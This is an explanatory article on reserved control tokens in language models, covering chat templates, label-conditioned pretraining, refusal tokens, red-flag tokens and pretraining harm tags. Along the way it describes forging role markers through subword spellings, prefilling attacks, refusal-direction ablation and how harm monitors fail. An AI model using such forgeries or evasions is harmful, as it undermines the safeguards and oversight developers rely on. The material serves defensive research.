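# Reserved control tokens in language models: how they steer behaviour and values, and how they can be forged

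## What a reserved control token is

A reserved control token is an entry in a language model's vocabulary that gives information about the text instead of standing for a piece of it. Most entries stand for words or fragments of words. Developers add a much smaller number to mark where a message begins, who wrote it, where a request to an outside tool ends, or whether a passage of training text is good or bad. Chat assistants rely on these tokens in every message because the model reads the conversation as a single sequence, so the speaker must be identified within it.

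A single reserved control token can change a model's behaviour a great deal. Training determines what the token means to the model. Who can insert one depends mostly on the software around the model, because a web page or email that an assistant reads enters the same sequence as the developer's own markers.

### From text to numbers

A language model works on numbers, so a program called the tokenizer first splits the text into tokens and replaces each one with a whole number, its token id. Many tokenizers use byte pair encoding, which starts from single bytes, finds the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a large sample of text, makes that pair a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary is full. Common words end up as one token and rare words as several. For example, Qwen's *Key Concepts*, the guide to Alibaba's Qwen models, splits "tokenization" into "token" and "ization". Qwen's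 vocabulary has 151,643 of these ordinary tokens, called subwords, and each typically covers three or four characters of English. Every possible byte has its own token, so the tokenizer can encode any text.

The model then looks up each id in a table with one row per token. The row is the token's input vector, a list of numbers that training adjusts. The model does not use the token's spelling, so two tokens that look alike can have quite unrelated rows. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two models whose weights anyone can download. Their vocabulary has 201,088 tokens and each vector has 2,880 numbers, so each model's table holds about 579 million numbers. A second table of the same size turns the model's final internal state into a score for every token that could come next.

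### One string, two encodings

A reserved token has an id and a row in the embedding matrix like any other token, but byte pair encoding did not produce it. Developers usually append it after the subwords. In Qwen, the subwords take ids 0 to 151,642, and its added-tokens file assigns the next three ids to markers for the end of a document, the start of a turn and the end of a turn.

Before byte pair encoding starts, the tokenizer searches the text for the exact strings that belong to added tokens and replaces each match with its id. Byte pair encoding then runs only on the remaining text. This is why special tokens are "never split", as Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the manual for a widely used library of open models, puts it. The documentation also advises developers to register any new chat control token as special.

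Qwen3 marks the start of each turn with a twelve-character string, the name im_start with a vertical bar and an angle bracket on either side. By default, this string reaches the model as one reserved token. The same characters can also go through byte pair encoding like any other text, which splits them into six subwords, as Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*. Both versions decode to identical text, so someone reading the server's log can't tell them apart. But the model receives quite different input, either a single vector that appeared at the start of every genuine turn during its chat training, or six vectors that appeared in all kinds of prose and code.

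Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, gives token ids from another model, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini. The marker that opens the assistant's turn has the single id 32001, but it becomes six ids when spelled out in subwords (529, 29989, 465, 22137, 29989, 29958). The id 29989 appears twice because the marker contains two vertical bars.

The standard spelling uses six ordinary tokens, but Zhan and colleagues counted 90 ways to build the Qwen3 marker from ordinary tokens, none of which contains the reserved id. They also compared the reserved token's vector with those of ordinary tokens using cosine similarity, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 means that their directions are unrelated. The nearest of Qwen3-8B's 151,643 ordinary tokens scored 0.070, so the direction of the reserved token's vector is almost unrelated to that of any single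 ordinary token.

The difference comes from training, which adjusts a row of the input table only when its token occurs in the input. (Some models share one table between input and output, so scoring possible next tokens also changes the rows.) A common subword's vector has to serve all sorts of contexts, while a reserved token occurs only where developers put it. In a note on its first models, Qwen wrote that special tokens "in theory" do not exist in input texts and appear only after processing. That holds as long as nobody types a special token's characters into a document that the tokenizer later searches for such tokens.

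The word "special" can be confusing because it is also the name of a software setting. A Hugging Face forum thread, *How to understand the special tokens?*, lists 26 added tokens in one Qwen tokenizer, compared with three in Qwen's guide. The configuration flags 14 of the 26 as special. The other 12, including the tags for tool calls and reasoning, lack the flag, but each still has its own id, so the model can use them as reserved tokens too. The flag affects how the tokenizer handles them, such as whether it drops them when it turns ids back into text.

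### What a chat template does

Applications store a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role and some content. In a two-message example with wording from Qwen's guide, one message has the role "system", which is for the developer's standing instructions, and the content "You are a cat." The other has the role "user" and the content "hello".

The chat template turns this list into one string. In Qwen's format, each message consists of the turn-opening marker, the role name, a line break, the message text and the turn-closing marker. The system message with the sentence about the cat comes first, followed by a line break and the user message "hello". The two messages use four reserved tokens in total. The role names "system" and "user" are ordinary subwords that act as roles only because they come directly after the opening marker.

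To get a reply, the application usually has the template add one more opening marker and the word "assistant", without a closing marker. The model writes the reply and then generates the closing marker, so reserved tokens are part of its output as well as its input. The serving software stops generation at that marker.

Small deviations from the template do harm. Hugging Face warns that some tokenizers add start and end tokens that the template already includes, and that the duplicates hurt performance. OpenAI says gpt-oss "will not work correctly" without its chat format, Harmony.

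### The jobs that reserved tokens do

Chat models all need to mark boundaries and roles, but they use different tokens to do it. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes a Llama 4 format in which one token starts the prompt, two enclose the role name, and one ends a turn. Phi-3 has a dedicated token for the assistant role, as Willison's example shows. Harmony has one token to start a message, one to separate the header from the content, and one to end the message.

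Tool calls need more reserved tokens. A tool is a function, such as a weather lookup, that the model can ask the application to run. Google's *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting* lists three pairs of tokens for this, which enclose the definition of a tool, the model's request and the result. In Google's example, a user asks for the temperature in London. The model writes a request between the request tokens, generates the token that opens a result, and stops. The application runs the function, fills in "15" and "sunny", closes the result and returns the sequence to the model. The text between the result tokens is the function's output, which neither the developer nor the model wrote. Gemma 4 also has a reserved token that works as a quotation mark, so that brackets and quotes inside a value are not mistaken for the structure around it.

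Companies differ on whose turn a tool result belongs to. Google's example puts it in the model's turn, Qwen treats it as a special kind of user message, and Meta gives it its own role. For Llama 3.1 and 3.3, Meta also documents a token that precedes program code for a tool to run, and another that ends such a message and indicates that the model's work is unfinished.

Other tokens separate reasoning from the answer. Qwen3 has an opening and a closing token for its thinking. In Gemma 4, a single token in the system turn switches thinking on, and a separate pair encloses the thoughts. Harmony has a token that introduces a "channel", followed by the channel's name: "analysis" for reasoning, "commentary" for tool calls and "final" for what the user should see. Some controls of this kind use ordinary words instead of reserved tokens. For example, developers set the amount of reasoning in gpt-oss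 by writing a phrase such as "Reasoning: low" in the system message.

Label tokens state a judgement about training text. Harm tags mark content as harmful, and the model learns to predict them. Both are harder to find in product documentation. Neither appears in Meta's list for Llama 4, which Meta calls complete, or among the 26 added tokens in the Qwen tokenizer. Most of what is known about them comes from research models.

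Finally, some vocabularies include spare tokens, which have no function until someone gives them one through training. Qwen's first models came with 205, numbered from 0 to 204, which Qwen invited others to use as they wished. Each spare token already has an id and a row in the embedding table, so developers can use it without enlarging the table.

### Where the meaning comes from

Pretraining is the long first stage, in which the model predicts the next token across a very large body of text and training adjusts all its numbers, including the input vectors, to reduce the error. OpenAI pretrained gpt-oss on trillions of tokens, and the larger model took 2.1 million hours of processor time. The text consists mainly of documents, not conversations. Qwen packs several documents into one training sequence and puts its end-of-document token between them, so the model learns during pretraining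 that the text after this token is unrelated to the text before it. The model mostly learns what the turn markers mean later. Qwen says its base models, which have had only pretraining, have not learned the chat template. OpenAI used the same tokenizer in every stage of training, so a reserved token can have an id from the start and still mean little until the training text uses it regularly.

Post-training turns that model into an assistant. Developers train it on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of conversations and tasks, written in the chat template. The model usually learns first by imitating good answers, then by reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach gpt-oss to reason step by step and use tools. It also trained the models to rank the roles when instructions conflict: system, developer,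 user, assistant, then tool. After such training, a role marker both identifies the speaker and affects how much weight the model gives to the words that follow, which gives attackers a reason to forge it.

Developers also add tokens to existing models, and each new token needs a vector. *Initializing New Word Embeddings for Pretrained Language Models* illustrates the problem with names from *The Lord of the Rings*. Once "Frodo" is a single token, the tokenizer produces an id that has no row in the model's embedding table, so the developer has to add a row and fill it before training starts. By default, *resize_token_embeddings*, a function in a popular training library, fills the new row with the mean of all the existing vectors.

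The mean is a safe choice for the new row. In the output table, it keeps the new token's probability very low. The model scores each possible next token by multiplying its final internal state by that token's row, and each token's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score. If the new row is the mean of n existing rows, the new token's score is the mean of their scores. The exponential of a mean is never larger than the mean of the exponentials, so the new token's probability is at most 1/(n + 1). With a vocabulary of Qwen's size, that is less than one in 150,000. The model therefore goes on writing almost exactly as before, whereas a row of badly chosen random numbers could make the new token turn up everywhere.

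*Token Distillation* (2025) describes a more elaborate method that gives a new token a meaning immediately. The method starts from a word that the tokenizer splits, such as "palatable", which becomes "pal", "at" and "able". It records the model's internal states on a sentence containing the three pieces, then runs the sentence again with a single new token in their place. It adjusts only the new token's vector, keeping the rest of the model frozen, until the states match as closely as possible. This suits new words because the old spelling already means something to the model. It is less useful for a control token, whose spelling is arbitrary and whose function may not match that of any existing phrase.

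A new control token usually starts out close to meaningless. If a developer adds two at once and sets both embeddings to the mean of the existing ones, their vectors are identical, and the model cannot distinguish a token for good text from a token for bad text. It learns to tell them apart only from the training text in which each one appears.

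## Training on text labelled good and bad

In conditional training, developers put a label token in front of each training text, and the model learns to associate the token with whatever those texts have in common. For example, if one token comes before polite sentences and another before rude ones, the model learns to use the tokens to predict what follows. Anyone who can choose the token can then control the tone of the model's output. The label can mark where a text comes from, as in the first large model of this kind, or how good somebody judged it to be.

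### Control codes in CTRL

In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a 1.63-billion-parameter model on 140 gigabytes of text. Each training sequence began with a control code, a token for the source of the text, such as Wikipedia, Books or Reviews. CTRL learned p(x | c), the probability of a text x given its control code c, whereas an ordinary language model learns p(x).

Given the opening words "A knife", the model wrote a passage with a scream and a spider under the Horror code, and a satisfied customer's review under the Reviews code. Adding a rating after the Reviews code made the model write praise (5.0) or a complaint (1.0).

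Many web pages in the training data had their address as a control code, and the model learned how the parts of an address relate to the text that follows. Keskar and colleagues made up three CNN addresses for a story about a US president meeting a British prime minister, changing only the year. The model wrote about Bush and Blair for 2007, Obama and Cameron for 2014, and Trump and May for 2018.

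The model can also use the codes to rank the likely sources of a sentence, because by Bayes' rule the probability of code c given text x, p(c | x), is proportional to p(x | c) × p(c). Keskar and colleagues warned against treating these rankings as verdicts, because the model learns only which texts go with which sources, not whether a text is good or true. The same warning applies to the label "good", since the model learns only which texts carry it. The rankings were also fragile, and deleting the full stop from "Global warming is a lie." changed them.

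### From a score to a label

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, replaced the source with a judgement. They ran separate experiments on offensive language, personal data and the style of Python code, and the procedure was the same each time:

1. Split every training document into segments, which are sentences in prose and lines in code.
2. Score each segment automatically. For offensive language the scorer was Detoxify, a classifier that estimates the probability that a comment is toxic. For personal data it was Scrubadub, which finds names, addresses, phone numbers and the like. For code it was pycodestyle, which counts violations of PEP 8, the Python style guide.
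3. Compare the score with a threshold. Put the good token in front of a segment that passes and the bad token in front of one that fails.
4. Train the model to predict the next token, as in ordinary pretraining.
5. To generate text, start with the end-of-document token and the good token, and set the probability of the bad token to zero at every step.

For a document with segments x₁ to xₙ and labels c₁ to cₙ, training maximises log p(c₁, x₁, …, cₙ, xₙ). This is a sum over the segments, and each segment i contributes two terms:

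log p(cᵢ | everything before it) + log p(xᵢ | everything before it, cᵢ)

The first term teaches the model to guess the label from the preceding text, and the second teaches it to write text that fits the label. Because of the first term, the model could generate the bad token on its own and then write text to match, so step 5 blocks that token. In the experiments on offensive language and personal data, Korbak and colleagues also blocked the good token, so only the first sentence of a sample had a label. In the code experiment, the model could write the good token before each new line, and the software removed it afterwards.

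The threshold determines which text is labelled good. For personal data and code style it was zero, so a single violation made a segment bad. For offensive language, the threshold that worked best was a toxicity score of 0.00056. At that setting, a sentence that Detoxify gives a 99.9% probability of being harmless still gets the bad token. The bad token therefore covered a lot of text that few readers would object to.

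Keskar and colleagues had given each sequence one code naming its source. Korbak and colleagues found that labelling single segments worked substantially better than labelling whole documents. Their models were small, with 124 million parameters, and were trained on 3.32 billion tokens.

### Results against filtering and other methods

Korbak and colleagues compared conditional training with ordinary pretraining and with four other methods that use the same scores. Filtering drops every document whose average score is too poor and repeats the rest to fill the token budget. Unlikelihood training keeps the bad segments but lowers the probability of their tokens. The other two, reward-weighted and advantage-weighted regression, come from reinforcement learning and give more weight to text that scores well.

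Each model's score is an average over 4,096 samples. On offensive language, the average toxicity score was 0.0141 for the ordinary model and 0.0011 for the conditional one, about a thirteenth as high. The conditional model also had the best score on personal data, but filtering did better than it on code style. The two regression methods improved little on ordinary pretraining, and unlikelihood training worked well only for offensive language.

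To test whether the methods reduced ability, Korbak and colleagues measured how far each model's predictions were from those of GPT-3, a much larger OpenAI model, on text that GPT-3 had written. For code, they used OpenAI's Codex instead. On personal data and code, filtering produced the largest gap of any method. Conditional training offered the best compromise overall. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, the conditional model for offensive language averaged 71.4 after fine-tuning, against 72.1 for the ordinary model. The conditional model for personal data averaged 72.5, also against 72.1. However, on HumanEval, which tests whether generated code solves a problem, all the feedback methods did worse than ordinary pretraining, except that filtering caught up when the model had 100 attempts per problem.

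The comparison with filtering was not quite even, because the labels applied to sentences and the filter to whole documents. The filter had to keep or remove a document with one insult and fifty useful sentences, while conditional training could label the insult alone. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, compared token and document filtering as ways to keep medical knowledge out of models while preserving related knowledge such as biology. Token filtering removed as much medical ability as document filtering and did less damage to knowledge of biology. In their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, token filtering set back the learning of medicine as much as using about 7,000 times less compute would, compared with about 30 times less for document filtering. This means that conditional training beat a weaker filter than the ones now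 available, but it doesn't overturn the 2023 ranking, because Rathi and Radford studied knowledge and not offensive behaviour.

Korbak and colleagues also attacked their models with prompts written by InstructGPT, another OpenAI model. The prompts that drew out the most bad text served as examples for the next round. After ten rounds, the conditional models still scored up to ten times better than ordinary ones on offensive language and personal data, but the scores kept getting worse from round to round, with no sign of levelling off.

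The results for the worst single prompts are less favourable to the conditional model. The most effective prompt against the ordinary model produced replies with an average toxicity of 0.96, compared with 0.16 for the conditional model. But the conditional model did worse on personal data. A list of placeholder email addresses drew an average score of 0.058 from it, while the best prompt against the ordinary model reached only 0.036. A few extreme prompts can't settle which model is safer, but they do show that a prompt can set up a pattern that the conditional model continues despite the good token.

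### Labels from the start or at the end

Developers usually correct a model's behaviour only after pretraining. Korbak and colleagues compared this approach with using labelled text from the start. They took ordinary models that had completed 50% or 90% of their training and fine-tuned them on labelled text for the remaining 1.66 billion or 300 million tokens, approximately. On personal data, the model trained with labels from the start scored 0.0013, compared with 0.0018 for the longer fine-tuning run and 0.0023 for the shorter one. The gap in robustness was larger. The attacker needed ten rounds to bring the fully labelled model to the score that a fine-tuned model reached after one.

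Korbak and colleagues conclude that it is better never to learn bad behaviour than to learn it and then unlearn it. The experiment supports this, but it doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because the models with early labels also saw more labelled text. The fine-tuned models were also at a disadvantage because their good and bad tokens were new. Korbak and colleagues started both tokens at the mean of the existing vectors, with a little random noise to make them differ, but performance still dropped noticeably for the first 100 million tokens, which was a third of the training in the shorter run.

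Labelling all the training text may be unnecessary. Korbak and colleagues cite Google's PaLM 2, which achieved good results on toxicity with control tokens in only a fraction of its pretraining data.

### Why the label changes the output

A model without labels has to work out for itself what kind of text it is continuing. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, write this as a formula, which they use to motivate MANCELLE, a model with a separate input for labels. Let f stand for the label that a text would have had. Then

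p(next token | context) = Σ_f p(next token | context, f) × p(f | context)

The sum runs over all possible values of the label f. In each term, the first factor is the prediction for text with that label, and the second is the model's estimate of the probability that the current text has it. The prediction is therefore a mixture whose proportions depend on the context. In the paper's example, the training data comes from Wikipedia and Reddit, and a few Reddit-style sentences are enough to shift the prediction towards Reddit. The estimate of f, in the paper's words, "belongs to whoever writes the context". If the developer supplies f as an input, the second factor disappears from the prediction.

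As an invented example, suppose that 5% of documents are bad throughout and the rest are good. The next word is an insult 20% of the time in bad documents and 0.1% of the time in good ones. A hostile sentence is 20 times as common in bad documents as in good ones. The odds that a document is bad start at 1 to 19. One hostile sentence multiplies them by 20, giving 20 to 19, and a second gives 400 to 19.

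| Context (invented numbers) | Chance that the document is bad | Chance of an insult without a label | Chance of an insult with the good label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral opening | 5% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| One hostile sentence | 51% | 10.3% | 0.1% |
| Two hostile sentences | 95% | 19.1% | 0.1% |

In the first row, for instance, the chance without a label is 0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 0.1%, or about 1.1%. Two sentences from an attacker raise it to 19.1%, although the model itself is unchanged.

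The last column understates the risk because it assumes that the context affects the next word only through the label. In the formula, the first factor also depends on the context. Even in text labelled good, a reply to two hostile sentences is more likely to contain an insult than a reply to a weather report. If the true figure after the hostile sentences were 2%, the good label would still cut the risk to about a tenth, but the attacker would have raised it twentyfold. The list of email addresses probably worked this way, because after five addresses in a row, a sixth is the obvious continuation under either label.

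Bayes' rule gives another view of the same method. In his doctoral thesis, Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, treats alignment in general as conditioning a pretrained model on evidence about what people prefer. For a label token this means

p(x | good) = p(good | x) × p(x) / p(good)

With a fixed threshold, p(good | x) is 1 for segments that pass and 0 for those that fail. Given the good label, a perfect conditional model would therefore write ordinary text without the failing segments, which is also the aim of filtering by segment. Unlike a model trained on filtered text, the conditional model also learns facts, vocabulary and grammar from the bad text, while associating its style with the bad label. This may be why filtering nearly matched conditional training on behaviour but did worse on ability.

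### The cost on text without labels

Most text that a model processes in use has no labels, and a model trained only on labelled text handles it less well. Korbak and colleagues noticed this early and left a random 1% of sentences unlabelled, which made the model slightly more like GPT-3 and barely harmed its behaviour. They conjecture that GPT-3's writing, which contains no label tokens, falls outside the distribution of the training text when every sentence is labelled, and that leaving a few sentences unlabelled brings it back within that distribution.

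The drop in performance when labels are missing is clearer in larger models. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each web page's domain name in front of its text. When they did this throughout training, a model with 1.6 billion parameters did much worse without the domain names than a model trained in the ordinary way, with 28.8% accuracy on a set of hard science questions compared with 42.7%. They solved the problem by using plain text for the last 10% of training, and called the method MeCo, for metadata conditioning then cooldown. Tested without labels, the MeCo model averaged 56.7% across ten tasks, compared with 55.7% for an ordinary model trained on the same amount of data. The ordinary model needed 50% more data to catch up.

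Unfamiliar formatting may be only part of the problem. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) offers another explanation, based on artificial languages whose hidden structure the researchers knew exactly. Models trained with labels did better on tasks with long prompts but were worse at inferring the hidden structure from short ones. In the mixture formula, a model that always receives f gets little practice at estimating p(f | context), and a short prompt contains little evidence about f.

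This second explanation fits MeCo better than it fits the work of Korbak and colleagues. MeCo computes the training error only on the document, so the model never has to predict the domain name. Korbak and colleagues include the labels in the training error, so their model practised predicting the label before every segment. Comparing short and long prompts could help to separate the two explanations. If the only problem were an unfamiliar format, results should be worse on long prompts too, while a lack of practice at inference should hurt results most on short prompts. MeCo's final phase can't separate the explanations, because training on plain text provides both the familiar format and the practice.

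### Labels in ordinary words

MeCo's label is a domain name written in ordinary subwords rather than reserved tokens, so people can write new labels after training. Gao and colleagues invented a web address for each test task, such as a fact-quiz site for science questions, and MeCo's average score rose from 56.7% to 57.2%. The ordinary model gained only 0.1 points from the same addresses. Real addresses could change scores more. On everyday-knowledge questions without worked examples, MeCo scored 54.7% with no address, 60.9% with a trivia site's address and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, an image board known for offensive posts.

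Gao and colleagues also repeated Korbak and colleagues' test for offensive language, with the same sampling settings and Detoxify classifier. Starting the text with the English Wikipedia's domain lowered the average toxicity of both models, but MeCo's fell further, to a level several times lower than in ordinary generation. The model had learned the style of Wikipedia, which contains few insults, without anyone scoring the training text for toxicity.

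They then replaced the domain names with hashes, arbitrary strings that still group pages by site. They concluded from the results that the label's main role in training is to group documents by source, so its wording mattered little for learning. The wording matters a good deal for steering, however, because an invented quiz site works only if the model can recognise "quiz" in the name, and a made-up hash would contain no such clue.

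In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) label training documents with ordinary words. A separate language model rates each document on style, expertise, educational value, accuracy and efficiency. The overall score becomes one of five labels from "low" to "high", written in square brackets, which the tokenizer treats like any other text. They aimed to make the model more capable, not to make it less harmful. They trained a model with 7.5 billion parameters from scratch and labelled only the mathematics and code in its data. Its average score over eight benchmarks rose from 43.1 to 48.7, and its score on school mathematics problems rose from 35.8 to 50.2, though its score on one set of science questions fell slightly.

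Cui and colleagues also continued training an existing model on labelled text, then tested it without a label. It did about as well as a model trained without labels, so the gain depended on including the label at the time of use. The model showed no sign of the large penalty that MeCo needs its final phase to correct, probably because it had already been trained on 95 billion tokens of unlabelled text.

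Replacing the five labels with written critiques of one or two sentences raised the average on a general data mixture from 53.1 to 55.7. Part of this benefit needs no special training. A baseline trained without labels or critiques averaged 46.8 when given the five short labels at test time, and 49.6 when given critiques instead. Praise for a careful solution already had a learned meaning that could guide the text that followed, whereas a new reserved token has none until the model is trained on it.

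The same familiarity makes ordinary words less reliable as controls. Web pages contain addresses and reviews contain the word "low", and any of these can nudge the model by accident. In the test above, the Wikipedia domain made even the ordinary model less toxic, although nobody had trained that model to treat it as a label. Users can also imitate such a label by typing it. Software can try to keep typed text from turning into a reserved token's id, but a plain-text label consists of the same tokens whether the developer or a user wrote it, so the model can tell the two apart only by position or context.

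Ordinary words are also harder to block. Korbak and colleagues could stop their model from switching to bad text by setting the probability of one token id to zero, but banning the word "low" would also ban it from sentences about temperature. *Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback* (2023) describes a way to avoid this. Its training texts contain feedback phrases such as "a good summary" and "a worse summary", each followed by an example, but the phrases themselves are left out of the training error. The model therefore learns to respond to the phrases without learning to write them, and in use the prompt contains "Good". MeCo also leaves its labels out of the training error, while Cui and colleagues include theirs in pretraining.

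A reserved token is the better choice for a control that only the developer should operate, provided that the software prevents anyone else from inserting the token's id. Ordinary words suit cases where anyone may steer the model, or where the developer can't list all the useful labels before training.

### What the good token has learned

A perfectly trained good token reproduces the scorer's decisions, and in Korbak and colleagues' experiments these differ from what most people mean by good. Scrubadub looks for names of people and organisations, so a sentence about Marie Curie can get the bad token just like one that reveals a stranger's phone number. The code style tool checks layout, not whether the program works. This fits the HumanEval result, where a model trained to write tidy code solved fewer problems than an ordinary one.

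Korbak and colleagues scored their samples with the same tools that had labelled the training text. The thirteenfold drop in toxicity therefore shows that the model learned Detoxify's standard very well, but not how far human readers would agree that the text was less toxic. The MeCo test is more independent on this point, because Detoxify judged the output but had no part in the labels.

Scorers can be badly wrong, especially about rare and extreme text. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to re-rate 975 documents that a much weaker classifier had put in its most severe category. Opus rated only 2.7% of them severe and 61% benign. If a token marking text as bad had been trained on that category, most of the text it marked would have been harmless.

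Random labelling errors put some good text behind the bad token and some bad text behind the good one, which weakens the contrast between the tokens but doesn't reverse it. Systematic errors become part of what the tokens mean. If a scorer marks down every sentence that mentions a certain religion, the text behind the good token will tend not to mention it, and more training will make the model better at avoiding it. Cui and colleagues met a milder form of this problem. Their critiques raised the score on one programming benchmark from 35.7 to 45.9 but lowered it on another from 49.6 to 47.5. They blame a rating scheme designed for prose, which ignored whether code was correct or well organised.

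The essay *How to Control an LLM's Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)* is more hopeful. It proposes labels for deceit, power-seeking and criminality in place of swearing and code layout. It mainly argues that the scorer would only need to recognise deceit in existing human writing, whose writers were not trying to fool it, whereas a capable AI under training might learn to. One reader objected that a model confined to good text could not explain why something is bad, or warn anyone about a danger. The author replied that the scorer should label lies but not reports about lies. That would answer the objection, but it makes the scorer's task much harder, because the same words can be used to deceive or to expose a deception. Another reader worried about the switch for bad behaviour that such training leaves inside the model.

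Several experiments could show whether a model has learned a broader meaning for the good token than its scorer's standard. The simplest is to have people, or an unrelated classifier, grade the same samples. If the improvement shrinks a lot, the model has learned quirks of the original scorer. Another is to test for transfer, such as whether a good token trained only on labels for offensive language also makes the model more honest. Korbak and colleagues trained a separate model for each of their three tasks and did not test this.

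The most direct test uses texts on which people and the scorer disagree, such as a politely worded threat or a history book that quotes an insult. As in CTRL, Bayes' rule turns the model into a judge of its own labels:

p(good | x) / p(bad | x) = [p(x | good) / p(x | bad)] × [p(good) / p(bad)]

A researcher computes the probability the model assigns to each text after the good token and after the bad one, and compares the ratio of the two with the scorer's labels and with people's judgements. If the ratios match the scorer's labels on the polite threat and the history book, the token stands for the scorer's standard, including its mistakes. If they match people's judgements instead, training has produced a concept closer to people's than the labels were.

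## Tokens a model emits to flag harm or to refuse

Conditional training makes a model steerable and also teaches it to predict the label from the text so far. Several safety methods rely on that prediction. Developers train the model to predict a reserved token where text is harmful or where it should refuse, and software uses the token's probability as a warning. Reading this probability takes little extra compute because the model already scores every possible next token.

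### Refusal tokens

The simplest place for such a token is the start of the reply. Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, fine-tuned Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on conversations in which every refusal began with a "refuse" token and every other reply with a "respond" token. When the model receives a question, it computes the probability of the refuse token. If that probability exceeds a set threshold, the software inserts the token and the model writes a refusal. An operator can get more refusals by lowering the threshold, without retraining the model.

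Most of these refusals had little to do with harm. The training data also covered questions that are incomplete, have no definite answer, need abilities the model lacks, or treat it as a person. The test had 1,000 questions the model should refuse and 379 similar ones it should answer. Jain and colleagues scored it with F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when the model misses a refusal or refuses needlessly. Adding the two tokens to the training data raised F1 from 0.918 to 0.940 before any threshold adjustment, and needless refusals fell from 18.2% to 13.3%.

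Setting T to 0.1 then raised refusals overall, including needless ones, which reached 22.8%. Separate tokens for the five categories gave finer control. When Jain and colleagues lowered the threshold for only the two categories that the model refused least often, F1 rose from 0.935 to 0.946, while needless refusals rose only from 11.6% to 11.9%. Finding good thresholds took little compute because checking which token comes first takes a single pass through the model, without generating a full reply.

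The model's reply usually matches the token it emits, but not always. It refused in 1,019 of 1,048 cases after the refuse token and answered in 277 of 323 after the respond token. In many of the mismatches after the refuse token, the model disclaimed any personal opinion and then answered the question.

The probability of a refusal token measures the model's decision to refuse, which can differ from its judgement of harm. If a clever prompt gets the model to answer, the refusal token will probably have a low probability. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) describes a similar problem with monitors that read a model's internal state at a token of the chat template. These monitors mostly detected the model's decision to refuse, and they caught only 15–20% of the harmful prompts that a keyword check counted as answered. Anyone who can write the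 respond token at the start of a reply can skip the decision, so Jain and colleagues warn that users of an online service should not have access to that token.

### Red flag tokens

A token at the start of a reply can't flag harm that appears later. In a prefilling attack, for example, the attacker writes the first words of the reply, such as "Sure, here is", and the model continues from there. In *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025) trained existing chat models from Meta, Mistral and Microsoft to predict a "red flag" token at any point in a harmful reply. They used one of the spare tokens already in each model's vocabulary as the red flag.

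For each harmful reply in the training data, they chose a random position i, usually near the start, and inserted the flag there. The training error has three parts:

error = 3 × L(flag) + 1 × D(after the flag) + 8 × D(harmless text)

L(flag) is the sum of −log p(flag | prompt and reply so far) over the positions up to i, so reducing it makes the flag more likely at all of them. For two of the three models, the sum skips the first 16 tokens, which keeps the model from judging the prompt alone. The two D terms are Kullback–Leibler divergences, which measure how far the model's predictions have moved from the original model's, one on the rest of the harmful reply and the other on harmless conversations. Together they keep all predictions except the flag close to the original, so the model doesn't learn to stop when it predicts the flag, and the provider has to intervene.

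Xhonneux and colleagues counted a reply as flagged if the flag's probability exceeded 0.001 for the Meta and Microsoft models, or 0.01 for Mistral's. At probabilities near these thresholds, the model would rarely generate the flag. Instead of using a threshold, a provider could add a constant b to the flag's score, which multiplies its odds by e^b. With b = 6.9, a probability of 0.001 becomes about 50%, and the flag starts to appear in the output.

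The test used 159 harmful prompts and counted either a refusal or a flag as a successful defence. The trained models stopped nearly all prefilling attacks, and nearly all attacks that asked for up to 16 different replies in the hope that one would be harmful. Their scores on general benchmarks hardly changed. The models often emitted the flag without refusing, so it provides information that a refusal token would not. The flag also worked in conversations of about 2,000 tokens, although the training data contained only single exchanges.

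Attacks on the model's internals were harder to stop. One removes the direction in the model's internal state associated with refusing. The Meta model still raised the flag after this edit, but the attack succeeded against the other two.

To make the flag meaningful, Xhonneux and colleagues hid the prompt and the earlier part of the reply half the time when computing D(after the flag) during training. The model then had to predict the rest of a harmful reply from the flag alone. This probably also makes the flag a cue for harmful text, which gives the provider another reason to deny users access to it.

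### A harm tag throughout pretraining

Both methods add the token to a model after pretraining. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) put a harm tag into the pretraining data and made several other changes. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters and used classifiers to score the web text from 0 (safe) to 5. A language model rewrote text scored 1 to 3 to add context and explain the risks. For instance, a page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. Text scored 4 or 5 became dialogues in which someone refuses a harmful request, and then articles that teach the moral behind the refusal.

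The harm tag marks unsafe text that stays in the data. The software inserts the tag with a probability of 5% before each word of an unsafe segment, and never inserts it in safe text. The model then learns to predict the next token as usual, including the tags.

The random placement determines what the tag's probability means. In an unsafe segment the next token is the tag about 5% of the time, and in a safe one it never is, so a model that has learned this perfectly will predict

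p(tag | text so far) ≈ 0.05 × p(segment is unsafe | text so far)

A reading of 0.04 therefore means that the model assigns about an 80% probability to the text being unsafe. The reading can't go much above 0.05, so the tag will almost never be the most likely next token, even in extremely harmful text. Software that always picks the most likely token therefore has to check the tag's probability to detect unsafe text.

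Maini and colleagues tried tagging 3%, 5% and 10% of positions, and 5% gave the lowest attack success rate. They report only the ranking, so the gain over the other two rates could be small. A higher rate gives a stronger signal but interrupts the text more often.

### One step of Safe Beam Search

The tag affects the output through Safe Beam Search, a variant of a standard way to generate text. Ordinary beam search keeps several partial replies, called beams. At each step it extends every beam with a few likely next tokens and keeps the most probable results. Safe Beam Search adds a check between these two operations:

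1. Extend each beam with its most likely next tokens.
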